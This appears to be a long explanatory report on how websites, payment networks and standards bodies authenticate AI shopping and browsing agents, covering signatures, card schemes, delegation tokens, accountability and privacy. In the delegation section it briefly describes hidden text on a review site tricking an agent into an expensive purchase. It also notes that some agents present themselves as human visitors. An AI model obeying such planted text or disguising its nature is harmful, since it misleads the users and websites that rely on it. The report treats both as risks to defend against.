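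Gillmor's example is a strong objection to websites requiring signatures, but a weaker one to letting agents sign. Meunier and Major leave it to agents whether to sign and to websites whether to require signatures, so the price-checking bot would have a problem only if websites began refusing unsigned visitors.

The objectors have since produced an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), which would let websites recognise wanted traffic without tying each request to a particular sender. The agenda for July's meeting (IETF, 2026) gave this draft and the signature draft 40 minutes each. The group's eventual standard could therefore look quite different from the signatures in use now.

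### Who signs and who checks

Companies have not waited for the standard.

| Company | Agent or browser | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Every request |
| Google | Google-Agent | Some requests, as an experiment |
| Amazon | AgentCore Browser | Requests from customers who switch signing on |
| Meta | Muse | Some requests, since October 2026 |
| Cloudflare | Its hosted browser for agents | Every request |
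| Browserbase | Browsers for AI applications | Enough for Cloudflare to recognise it as a signed agent |

Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and the hosting company Vercel automatically verify OpenAI's signatures, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. But at launch, the cloud browser that these signatures identify could not log in to websites or make payments, which are the things websites are most reluctant to let agents do.

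Google's experiment began in March 2026, when it introduced Google-Agent, the name its hosted agents use for tasks that people give them (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026)). Google tells websites to keep checking network addresses as well as signatures, because it does not yet sign every request. It also cites the standard's draft status as one reason for caution, so the working group's delay is probably slowing adoption somewhat.

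Amazon's cloud business has offered signing since October 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) names Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN as companies that recognise the signatures. Signing reduces CAPTCHAs only at websites that allow verified bots. Amazon's own store keeps Muse out, even though Amazon sells agents easier access to other companies' websites.

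Cloudflare says it encourages operators to sign by giving priority to well-formed applications with signatures in its verified bots programme. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* lists Shopify and Visa among companies that had implemented Web Bot Auth by October 2025. Visa is also one of several firms building payment schemes on signatures.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much agent traffic is signed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) comes closest, but it covers agents rather than traffic. Of the 30 agents it examined, only ChatGPT Agent had documented request signing, while six used browser-like names and home or local network addresses that made them resemble people. Google and Meta have since begun signing requests.

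Arkose Labs reported that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions had no verified identity between July and September 2026, which suggests that at most 2.3% had a signature Arkose recognised. The figures cover only Arkose's customers, and the quarter ended before Meta started signing Muse's requests. The share is probably higher now, but still small if Meta signs as few of those requests as DataDome observed in October.

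Web Bot Auth's signatures can help Walmart recognise Muse, whatever other agents do, but the standard doesn't attempt to find every agent. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect browsing agents, calls such voluntary systems ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves. That is true if a website wants to find every agent. A website that wanted to refuse all unsigned agents would also need bot detection, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either.

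## Will payment systems require it first?

Payment companies have a stronger reason than most websites to demand proof of who runs an agent, because their mistakes cost money. A shop that sends out a $180 tent and then faces a disputed payment can lose the tent, the $180 and a fee to its bank, while a restaurant that shows its menu to an impostor loses almost nothing.

Contracts settle in advance who takes that loss. Under the card networks' rules, the shop usually pays when a cardholder denies making an online purchase. If the cardholder's bank confirmed her identity at the time, for example by sending a code to her phone, the bank usually takes the loss instead. A network that changes these rules changes the incentives of every shop that takes its cards. ChatGPT's agents can reach about 175 million merchants through Visa, according to *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard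 for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

The networks have used this power before. In October 2015 they made American shops without chip readers bear the losses from counterfeit copies of chip cards, though magnetic stripes still worked. A similar rule for agents seems more likely than outright refusal, because the networks earn money on every purchase. They could leave shops with the losses from unregistered agents and move the losses from registered ones to the banks.

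Visa has another reason to want agents to identify themselves, which is that a legitimate agent filling in a payment form can look rather like a bot committing fraud. According to VentureBeat, Visa stopped $40 billion of fraud in the year to September 2023, nearly double the previous year's total, and much of it involved bots that tried combinations of card numbers until one worked.

### Buying a tent with a Visa-approved agent

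Visa and Cloudflare announced the Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October 2025 with twelve partners, including Shopify, Stripe and Microsoft, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*.

The agent's developer must already have applied to Visa. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets agents through a programme called Visa Intelligent Commerce, and each approved agent gets its own signing key. The matching public key goes into a directory, which Visa would host itself, at least at first, according to Lohe and Allen in Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*. Under Web Bot Auth, by contrast, an operator can publish a key without anyone's approval. Visa's scheme therefore won't recognise an agent with a valid Web Bot Auth signature unless Visa has listed its key.

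When the agent opens the shop's pages, it signs its requests with a tag that means "browsing", then switches to a different tag when it is ready to pay. Every signature must include a single-use nonce to prevent replays. The agent can also tell the shop which product it wants and, according to Visa, send details that help the shop recognise a returning customer.

The shop can leave the checking to Cloudflare, but it decides what to do with the result. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how to recognise an approved agent but not how to treat the others. Lohe and Allen planned a ready-made rule that would admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard to a site that keeps out most other automated traffic. A shop that switched on such a rule would be requiring authentication, even if Visa did not.

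The shop then tells the agent how it wants to be paid. One option is a network token, a substitute for the card number that a thief would find much harder to use elsewhere. Another is guest checkout, where the agent fills in the same form as a person would. The user may also have set limits. An industry guide by Digital Applied (2026) describes limits on spending and on the type of shop, which apply before an agent's payment goes through, so the purchase of a $250 tent could be blocked at this point.

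### Who pays for the wrong tent?

A dispute is harder to resolve when the agent misunderstood the user than when a shop or a thief is at fault. A spending limit of $200 would not stop the agent from mistakenly buying a two-person tent for $180. If the shop sent the wrong tent, the user can return it under the usual rules. If a thief used her card, the absence of a signature from her agent helps her case.

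The signature is little help there, because it shows that a registered agent visited and paid, while the argument is about what the user told the agent. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a purchase by someone the cardholder authorised does not normally count as unauthorised. Her bank could say that she told the agent to buy a tent and it bought one. The shop could say that it supplied what the agent ordered. The developer could point to an ambiguous instruction, or to its terms of service.

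Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, makes the general point that rules about which agents may enter do not settle who answers for their errors. In April, the newsletter *The Agentic Commerce Frontier* (2026) also treated as an open question who would be liable when an agent follows its user's wishes but the outcome is bad. It was discussing FACT, a system proposed by the company Fime that would check an agent's purchases against the user's intent and keep evidence about each transaction.

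Lohe and Allen describe no surcharge for unregistered agents in the two card schemes, and no rule that assigns losses to them. The ordinary rules presumably still apply, so the shop has the most to lose when a cardholder denies making a purchase. If the agent is registered, the shop and the bank at least have a company to pursue. The user of a local agent is also its operator, so no third party would share the loss unless the software's maker was at fault.

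### Does Mastercard refuse unregistered agents?

Mastercard Agent Pay uses the same kind of signature, and Cloudflare checks it in much the same way against Mastercard's own directory. The entry rule sounds stricter, because Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they may transact on its network, according to Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce*. Approved agents pay with "agentic tokens", Mastercard's version of the substitute card number.

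Taken literally, this rule bars unregistered agents, but Mastercard can enforce it only where it can tell that an agent is paying. If OpenClaw types its owner's card number into a shop's ordinary payment form, the purchase will probably look to Mastercard like any other online sale. The requirement is therefore much weaker for these purchases than for those made with agentic tokens.

A developer using both schemes presumably has to register twice, since the networks keep separate directories. Digital Transactions reports that American Express is also building its own programme on Web Bot Auth, which could require a third registration. Repeated registration would be harder for a start-up with four employees than for OpenAI.

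### Google, OpenAI and Meta's routes

The other schemes mostly do different jobs. According to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), Visa's protocol proves an agent's identity, others handle shopping and payment, and the newest handles the customer's consent.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol concentrates on what the user authorised. The version Google first published, in September 2025, used signed records called mandates, one for the user's instructions and another for the final basket. In the dispute above, a mandate for a four-person tent would be much better evidence than proof of which agent placed the order. Walmart's financial app OnePay has adopted the protocol to supply payment details to Google's agents. EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol* lists spending limits, merchant restrictions and controls on reuse among the things users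 can define. An agent could satisfy all of these limits on delegation without appearing on any network's register, although a company like OnePay may choose which agents it serves.

Google also worked with Shopify to develop the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared format for shopping from search to checkout. Shopify has switched it on by default for its merchants. Amazon joined the council that steers the protocol, according to *The Agentic Commerce Frontier*, a few months before blocking Muse.

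OpenAI and Stripe launched their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 along with Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Everything-PR reports that OpenAI moved checkout back to merchants and their apps in March 2026. The protocol is still in use, and each payment request under it works once, up to a fixed amount and until a fixed time. Digital Applied notes that OpenAI is not the "merchant of record", the company legally responsible for the sale. The shop therefore normally handles refunds and disputed payments. An agent without a valid payment credential cannot use this checkout, but it can still try the shop's website. Stripe also uses the protocol for a "Buy now" button on Facebook, which a person presses rather than an agent.

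Meta and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, announced the newest scheme, the Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy), on 6 October 2026. Walmart, Shopify and Stripe were among the first partners. Dina calls Visa's protocol a rival, although Stripe and Shopify belong to both and the two protocols could easily work together.

A company that adopts Poppy publishes a file describing what agents may do on its site. The Personal Agent Protocol website gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the user signs in, and takes a booking only with her approval. The hotel can also choose which agents to allow. Poppy therefore lets each company decide whether to require strict authentication.

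Agents do have to identify themselves in a technical sense. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes a software kit for the October draft, where the agent holds its own keys and signs its sessions. Each company sees a different identifier for the user, so companies can't use it to link her visits. For important actions, the user approves the exact version the company proposed. If she approved the purchase of a four-person tent and the basket then changed to a two-person one, the agent would need to ask again.

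Poppy does not yet cover payments. Version 1.0 came out in mid-November, and Park (2026) notes in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* that signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still on the roadmap. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and asks the user to approve an upgrade before payment, but it was still working on purchases completed inside the chat. Mercury, which offers business and personal banking, accepts requests to send money but applies the account's own approval rules first.

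Park also checked what companies had published. Sierra had said that every Shopify store now publishes a Poppy file automatically. On 17 November, the files at three Shopify stores and at Mercury were all version 0.4, so an agent built only for the new, incompatible version 1.0 could not have used them. Sierra's count of more than 100 "design partners", whose logos include OpenAI's and Visa's, is therefore a poor measure of how many companies could take an order this way.

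| Scheme | What it asks of an agent | What happens to an agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa's approval and a listed key | Each shop decides |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registration before using agentic tokens | No agentic token, but ordinary card forms may work |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Evidence of what the user authorised | Depends on the shop and the payment provider |
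| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | A one-time, capped payment credential | No access to this checkout |
| Personal Agent Protocol | A signed session and any sign-in or approval the company wants | The company may block it; payment rules are still to come |

### A card number that hides the agent

Muse already buys things at shops that have joined none of these schemes. Meta connected it to Link, Stripe's digital wallet, for users in the United States. At more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse pays with the user's saved payment method. Elsewhere, Stripe says, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the purchase the user approved.

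A shop that receives the virtual card doesn't need to know that an agent is involved. Stripe knows because Meta built the connection with it, so the operator has identified itself to the wallet. The shop gets a card number that would be nearly worthless to a thief. If this arrangement spreads, payment companies could insist on knowing who runs every agent they serve, while shops never check a signature.

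Virtual cards also give unregistered agents a way around the networks' schemes. Some banks already issue these cards, and a user could give one to her local agent. She would have most of the same protection against theft, and the purchase would appear to the network as hers.

Shopify now offers another route through tools in its online stores, which an agent in the shopper's browser can call to search the catalogue, fill a cart and go to checkout. Shopify says that everything happens in the shopper's live session, so the store can treat the agent much as it would treat her. Shopify has therefore both joined Visa's scheme for recognising approved agents and made its stores easier to use for agents that may have no approval. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes how retailers also differ from one another, with each deciding whether and how to let agents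 in.

### Can an agent pay instead of proving who runs it?

Some newer systems let an agent pay a website without a card or an account. The best known is x402, named after the old web error code for "payment required". The agent asks for a page, and the site replies with a price and an address for the money. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached, usually in a stablecoin, a digital currency whose value follows the dollar. The site checks the payment and sends the page without needing to know the agent's name.

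Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* groups x402 with the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo announced in March 2026. Forrester says the Machine Payments Protocol lets agents pay without a person involved in the transaction.

Cloudflare took a more flexible approach to identity in August. *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* (Roberts, 2026) reports that a user can get a permanent web address for her agents to show to shops, or stay pseudonymous. She pays into a wallet by bank transfer, and Cloudflare's service converts the money into stablecoins. She can also set spending limits and a list of permitted shops, but both are optional, and a confused agent could spend the whole balance if she sets neither.

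Money could replace identity quite well for reading pages and buying data. If a site charged a tenth of a cent per page, an agent that opened 30 pages to compare tents would pay three cents, while a crawler that copied ten million pages would pay $10,000. The site would recover some of its costs from both and have little reason to identify them. Spammers who paid people to solve CAPTCHAs were also buying entry, but the websites got none of the money.

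Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, told Roberts that the early users would probably be developers and AI companies buying data, with ordinary shoppers following later. That order makes sense because a buyer who pays a fraction of a cent for a bad page can stop using the site and doesn't need a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after a dispute.

Buying a tent is different. Stablecoin transfers generally can't be reversed, so a shop that accepts one faces much less risk from an unknown agent than a shop that takes a card. The user takes on that risk instead, because she has no card network to appeal to if the shop keeps her $180 and sends nothing. Anonymous agents could buy more easily, but their users would have more need to check the shop. The shop also needs a delivery address, so the customer would rarely be anonymous to it anyway.

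Payment does not show that an agent has permission, either. A bank cannot let a stranger see a customer's account for five cents. Charging for entry does not help a ticket seller limit each fan to four seats if touts will pay more than fans. Amazon may value its hold on its customers more than any fee an agent would pay.

Cloudflare's wallet may hide the user's name from the shop, but she filled it by bank transfer from an account in her name. As with Muse's virtual card, a payment company could know who the customer is even though the website does not.

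The card networks may still extend their registers to these payments. Lohe and Allen list micropayments among the ways a shop can ask a registered agent to pay. Electronic Payments International reports that Visa is working with Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that helped develop x402, to make the two systems work together. A website could then charge an unknown agent for a page and ask for Visa's approval only when the agent tried to buy the tent.

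## What would authentication do for accountability?

A fee paid in advance covers the cost of an agent's visit, but not harm discovered later. If a hotel learns days afterward that an agent booked a room with a stolen card, it needs someone who can explain the booking, prevent another like it or pay for the loss. The main argument for authentication is that it would make that person or company easier to find.

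### The case for giving agents IDs

Chan, Kolt and colleagues made this argument in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), before shopping agents were common. They worried that investigators would not know whom to question after an incident, and that people would not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They compared the remedy to aircraft IDs, which identify one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. They proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. For the hotel, a company ID would lead only to Meta, while an instance ID would lead to the session that booked the room. They thought IDs were most justified where an AI system could have large effects, for example by moving money or contacting people, so the case is weak for an agent that only reads a menu.

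*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats IDs as one part of a larger system that also needs ways to report incidents and reverse an agent's actions. An ID alone is little help to the hotel if nobody has to respond to its complaint.

Cloudflare made the case from the websites' side in its November post on agents and humans, by Bryan Becker. The post rests on what Becker calls the Intermediation Principle, that users and websites should keep the same business relationship and the same responsibilities for security when an agent comes between them. Becker wants websites to be able to hold an agent's operator to account as well as the user, because agents don't tire and can do many things at once. For example, a user who asks for a table is hardly to blame if her agent holds tables at thirty restaurants before choosing one.

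Becker lists 14 problems that agents create for websites. According to Rijo, the costs include disputed purchases, misused passwords and articles read without anyone seeing an ad. Authentication could help only with the first two. The post also sets out a four-level scale of user identity and announces a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will take the work to standards bodies. Cloudflare did not name the coalition's members, so it is unclear whether Meta or OpenAI has agreed to anything. Their cooperation matters most because they know who their users are.

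### One fraudulent booking among a million users

Suppose a million people use the same hosted agent and a hundred of them are fraudsters. One fraudster uses the agent to log in to a hotel-booking site and reserve a £600 room with a stolen card. He stays the night, and the cardholder disputes the payment a week later.

If the agent looks like an ordinary browser, the site has its user's account, the name he gave and a network address. The site can close the account, but he can open another. It can also block the address, but that may belong to the agent's operator and serve thousands of other customers. Cloudflare has acknowledged that blocking the source of an attack with its own defences could shut out everyone on an agent platform, including people who only want to order pizza.

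If an agent carries its operator's signature, the site knows where to complain about a fraudulent booking. The operator can use the time of the booking to identify the user, read his instructions to the agent and suspend him, which also protects other websites. If the operator ignores the complaint, the site can only put up with the fraud or block all million of the operator's users, 999,900 of whom are honest. A small hotel site can't credibly threaten to block all of Meta's users, but it can credibly threaten to block a start-up's, and may do so without complaining first.

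Cloudflare's answer is the Hashed User ID, which Lee describes in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* as a code that Cloudflare computes from the username a customer enters at login. The same username always produces the same code at one website and a different code at another, and Cloudflare does not log or store the username itself. The site can see which accounts are most active, notice one that logs in from several countries in a day, and block that account while still serving the agent's other users.

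| What the site can identify | What it can do about the fraudster | Effect on the agent's other users |
|---|---|---|
| Neither operator nor user | Close his account or block the address | Some may lose access too |
| The operator | Also ask the operator to suspend him | None if the operator acts; otherwise the site must block everyone or no one |
| The operator and his account | Also block his account at the CDN | None |

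The last row is less of an advance than it looks, because the site gave the fraudster his account and could always have closed it. The Hashed User ID mainly helps the site's security staff, who can compare accounts with network patterns and stop requests before they reach the site. For instance, they might find that forty new accounts behave like his.

The hashed username also identifies an account at the website, not the person using the agent. A user who signs up again with a different username gets a different code, and one who books as a guest may have no username to hash. An identifier supplied by the operator would work better, because it could stay the same when the user changed accounts. The Personal Agent Protocol, which gives each company a different identifier for the same user, is closer to this.

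Small sites may not get the tool. Lee offered it first to large customers who pay for Cloudflare's bot management, and Cloudflare's documentation says they must switch it on.

### A credential for one task

Neither kind of identifier records what the user allowed her agent to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that does. It extends OAuth, the protocol by which a person gives one online service limited access to her account at another without sharing her password. The design uses three signed records, called tokens:

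1. The user's login provider issues a token that identifies her.
2. A second token identifies the agent and can carry information about it.
3. The user authorises a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long.

For a restaurant booking, the delegation token might contain the following, with invented details:

```
user:     u-48213 at login.example
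agent:    a-77 at agent.example
website:  restaurant.example
may:      book one table for 4, Friday, 19:00 to 20:30
          accept a cancellation fee of up to £20 a head
expires:  Friday, 12:00
```

The restaurant checks the signatures and the expiry time, confirms that the three tokens belong together, and compares the agent's request with the permissions. The permissions don't allow a booking for forty, so the restaurant can refuse it before any harm is done. An ID alone would help only afterwards. If the user's party doesn't turn up and she disputes the £80 fee, the restaurant also has evidence that she accepted it.

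Turning what people say into permissions like these is difficult. A user is more likely to ask for "somewhere nice on Friday, not too expensive" than to specify a fee per head. South, Marro and colleagues suggest translating such instructions into fixed rules that software can enforce and people can audit. If the user approves a wrong translation without reading it, the agent has valid permission to do something she never wanted, and the credential counts as evidence against her.

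### When the agent hires another agent

The user's agent might pass the booking to a specialist restaurant agent from another company, which might use a third company's hosted browser. If her agent gives the specialist its token, the restaurant can't tell that a different agent is using it. If the specialist shows only its own ID, the restaurant can't trace the booking back to her.

A better method gives the specialist a new token that refers back to the first but grants fewer permissions. For example, the user's agent could book and accept a fee, while the specialist could only book. The restaurant would check each step in the chain back to the user.

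OAuth can record such a chain, but websites can't do much with the record. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), an IETF standard, lets a token name the current actor and the earlier ones. Services must base access decisions on the current actor and treat the earlier ones as information only. Under this standard, the restaurant could log that one agent hired another, but it couldn't treat a trusted agent's hiring of the specialist as a reason to admit it.

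The chain breaks if any company along it does not issue linked tokens. It can also break when two companies define permissions differently. The user allowed her agent only to book, but the specialist's system might offer only "manage reservations", which includes cancelling them. If she changes her mind, her agent may lose its permission at once, while the specialist's token works until it expires or someone tells the restaurant she has withdrawn permission.

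Tracing harm afterwards also depends on records. If five companies handle a booking, each has a 90% chance of keeping a usable log, and failures are independent, the chance that all five logs survive is only 59%. According to Kotz, two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, told the US standards agency NIST that they want organisations to be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility, with a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did.

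Signatures don't reliably show that distinction. Suppose hidden text on a review site tricks the specialist into choosing an expensive set menu that is still within the user's limits. Nobody in the chain wanted the set menu, but every signature is valid and every log is complete.

It is also unclear what a website should identify when agents create other agents. Heather Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, recounts in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that engineers at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco discussed how OAuth's identifiers blur the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. The difference matters for sanctions. Blocking the software affects everyone who uses it, while blocking one copy may achieve nothing, because the copy might exist for only a minute.

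### Who can be punished?

Identifying an agent deters misconduct only if someone responsible for it has something to lose. Meta has money, a reputation and an address where it can be served with legal papers. The fraudster in the hotel example may have given a false name and may live abroad, so the hotel will probably never recover its £600 from him, and the practical sanction is a ban.

A ban works only if a new identity costs more than a fraudster can earn with it. If he makes £50 from each account before the site closes it and spends £2 setting up the next, he clears £48 every time, however reliably the site catches him. Lee describes a similar problem at a Cloudflare customer, which complained that more than half of its 1,000 new users in one month were fake identities that took a free trial and disappeared.

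*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to model a community in which anyone can drop a bad name and return under a new one for free. Members then have to treat newcomers worse than established members, because otherwise people could cheat, change names and cheat again. This disadvantages honest newcomers until they have built up a record.

The same would probably happen to agents, whose operators can abandon a name with a bad reputation by buying a new domain. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects more generally that the identity systems being built for agents can show a website who is visiting but not whether to let them in.

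Websites and operators can make identities harder to replace. Cloudflare's tools detect throwaway email addresses and rate how risky other addresses look, so a site can block or test people who sign up with suspicious ones. A fraudster has more to lose if an operator charges £20 a month, or lets only long-standing accounts make bookings, than if it offers its agent free to anybody. The operator can suspend him at every website at once, so making its accounts harder to replace probably deters more fraud than doing the same at one hotel site.

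### Stolen accounts and stolen tokens

A fraudster can also steal someone else's good record instead of building his own. If he logs in with an honest customer's password, he inherits her history, and when the site blocks her Hashed User ID, it punishes the victim. Lee writes that in an earlier analysis, 41% of logins on Cloudflare's network used leaked credentials. Many of these logins were presumably by the accounts' real owners using old passwords, so the figure does not measure theft, but it suggests that thieves would have plenty of accounts to choose from.

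Thieves can steal an operator's signing key in the same way and gain the trust that websites place in the operator. The key becomes more valuable to thieves as its signatures give access to more websites.

Delegation tokens carry the same risk, because many access tokens work for whoever holds them. A safer design ties the token to a private key that the agent must use with each request, so a copied token is useless by itself. NIST (2026) published final guidelines on 15 September to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. Narrow permissions also limit the damage. A thief with the restaurant token above could only book a table for four on Friday, not change the user's whole account as they could with her password.

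### What the identifiers reveal

Flanagan accepts that liability is a good reason to identify agents, but worries about what identification might reveal about their users. A person might use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, because she is looking for a new contract without telling her current clients, or because she is managing an illness. Identifying the software doesn't have to identify her, but the information exchanged to establish trust could let different services connect her activities.

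An agent can reveal more about a person than her browsing does. An airline that logs her visit learns which flights she looked at. In Flanagan's example, an agent's instructions might include a medical condition, a price limit and a job interview she is hiding from her employer. A delegation token that copied these instructions in full would be excellent evidence in a dispute but very bad for her privacy. The airline needs only the route, the dates, the price limit and any assistance she wants on board.

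Cloudflare's Hashed User IDs stop anyone from linking a customer's visits to two websites by comparing the codes. The websites themselves can still link her visits if her username is her email address, because they already have it and can compare it. The permanent web address that Cloudflare offers for a user's agents looks riskier, because shops that saw the same address could link her purchases. Even a pseudonym links her visits if she uses the same one everywhere.

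Keeping identifiers separate weakens accountability, since a fraudster banned by one hotel arrives at the next with no record. A hosted agent's operator knows that both bookings came from the same user, so it can suspend him without telling either hotel who he is. For hosted agents, this seems better than giving every website the user's name, provided that the operator acts on complaints. The operator ends up with a detailed record of its users' lives, but it already has most of that information. This doesn't work for local agents, which have no such operator.

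Some websites don't need to identify anyone. Flanagan points out that an agent can show it is authorised to take an action without revealing who authorised it, much as a cinemagoer can show a ticket without giving a name. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) similarly favours anonymous credentials, which prove a fact about their holder without identifying them.

### What the IETF and NIST have settled

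The IETF has several designs for delegation to agents but has not settled on one. At its November meeting, two working groups on authorisation and software identity held a joint session. A separate session on tracing delegation through agents was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to explore a subject, often before deciding whether to form a working group.

The proposals overlap enough to confuse specialists. Flanagan compiled a guide to them in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026), partly for her own benefit. Two independent proposals are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. The IETF's group on software identity is also working on an AI Identity Management System. A website that built its checks around any of these now might have to replace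 those checks later.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), asking how organisations use agents and what risks worry them. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for 10 November on the feedback and NIST's next steps. NIST plans to use the responses to choose the scope of a demonstration project. It has also begun a series of blog posts on the subject. The series includes *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), which argues that agents need a strong identity foundation, and an October follow-up, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

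NIST's planned project is mainly about agents inside organisations. According to Biometric Update, its premise is that a company's identity systems should recognise each agent, instead of letting agents run anonymously under shared credentials. A bank can impose that on its own staff because it chooses their software and can discipline anyone who gets around the rules. A restaurant has no such power over strangers' agents. NIST's work could still provide tested methods for issuing and checking credentials, but the restaurant would have to persuade Meta, OpenAI and thousands of smaller operators to use them.

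## Who would be shut out?

A small operator could adopt any of these methods and still find websites refusing its agent. Suppose a developer working alone writes TableWatch, an agent that looks for cancelled tables at fully booked restaurants, and thirty people use it. If websites demanded proof of who runs an agent, TableWatch would have to sign its requests, the companies that check signatures would have to recognise its key, and somebody would have to be accountable for what it did. Signing is easy, but getting the key recognised takes more work and depends on other companies' rules. Some agents also have nobody accountable for them except the person using them.

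### What signing costs

The developer needs a key pair, a domain name and somewhere to host a small file. A domain costs roughly £10 a year, and Cloudflare publishes free signing code in two programming languages. A competent programmer could probably set this up in a day or two.

The changing standard is a bigger nuisance than the price. According to Cloudflare's documentation from late August 2026, its servers accept only one type of key and reject the header format used in later drafts. So a developer who followed Meunier and Major's September draft exactly would produce signatures that Cloudflare could not verify until it updated its software. Cloudflare provides a web address for testing signatures, so the developer would discover the problem quickly.

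Signing can also help small operators. Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that a bot running on rented servers loses the reputation it has built whenever its network address changes. Companies that control their own addresses don't have this problem. If websites recognised TableWatch by its key, the developer could move to a cheaper host and keep the bot's reputation.

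### Could one person get on Cloudflare's list?

A signature achieves little if the website doesn't know whose key it is. Cloudflare's test address returns an error even for a well-formed signature if Cloudflare has not registered the key. The developer has to apply to have Cloudflare recognise his key.

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* gives the conditions in force since 1 July 2026, when the company merged signed agents into its verified category. Cloudflare now labels each entry "direct" if only the operator can send requests through it and "intermediary" if many users can, so TableWatch would be an intermediary.

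| Condition | What Cloudflare requires | Could TableWatch meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A form in Cloudflare's dashboard | Yes, with a Cloudflare account |
| Identity | A valid signature, or network addresses that Cloudflare can check | Yes, by signing |
| Conduct | Obeying robots.txt, reasonable request rates, no evasion or attacks | Yes, but it would lose some restaurants |
| Traffic | No stated minimum | Yes |
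| Staying on the list | Fixing security flaws and keeping to the declared purpose | Yes, with regular upkeep |

Low traffic used to be the obstacle for small agents. As of January 2025, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains. TableWatch would make only 600 if its thirty users each followed five restaurants and it checked each one four times a day. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (Nemethi, 2025) adds that Cloudflare dropped bots from its verified list when their traffic went quiet and restored them when it returned.

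The current conditions contain no traffic threshold, and neither do the automatic checks Laxman describes in *BotBase for Operators*, Cloudflare's August announcement of a new application system. Those checks cover whether the bot duplicates an existing entry, whether its user-agent string is distinctive and whether its proof of identity works. Staff review doubtful cases and might still consider traffic, but the rule that would have excluded TableWatch outright seems to be gone.

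The conduct condition is harder to interpret. Cloudflare's documentation makes no exception to robots.txt for visits that a user starts, yet OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will follow the file. It is unclear whether Cloudflare enforces this condition against OpenAI. The developer should assume that Cloudflare would enforce it against him. TableWatch would then have to skip any restaurant whose robots.txt blocks unfamiliar bots, even if the restaurant blocked them by accident.

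Staying on Cloudflare's list could be harder than joining it. Cloudflare may remove a service that has unpatched vulnerabilities, or whose addresses an attacker has taken over. TableWatch's only developer might be away when a security flaw needs fixing, whereas OpenAI has people on call. Cloudflare also forbids operators to list addresses that other services share. This rules out address lists for many cheap hosting plans, so signing is the better choice for a small project.

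If Cloudflare rejects him, he may not learn why. Laxman wrote that rejected operators would see the reason and how to fix it. By October, however, according to Cloudflare's help page, the dashboard did not show the reason and operators should contact support. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) notes that the company gave no target for review times.

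Under the written conditions, a one-person project could probably qualify if it has a domain, a purpose its developer can describe and someone to maintain it. Being on the list makes TableWatch eligible for admission, but whether it gets in still depends on each website's settings. Unlisted bots are also blocked less often today than Cloudflare's policy of blocking unverified bots suggests, since hardly any sites behind Cloudflare refused a bot with an unfamiliar name in the October test.

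### Which barrier stops whom

TableWatch is an easy case because it has an identifiable developer and one simple job. Other groups would face different problems.

| Group | Can it sign? | Would checkers recognise it? | Who could answer for it? | Evidence of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small agent companies | Yes | After applying to each list | The company | Partly documented |
| Open-source frameworks | Each copy can | Not as a single agent | Each user | Documented for hijacked copies, otherwise predicted |
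| People running models at home | Yes | Only if they register themselves | The user | Predicted |
| Small search engines | Yes | After applying to each list | The company | Partly documented |
| Archives | Yes | Large ones already qualify | The institution | Predicted |
| Researchers who audit websites | Yes | Yes, which may get them blocked | The researcher or her employer | Predicted |
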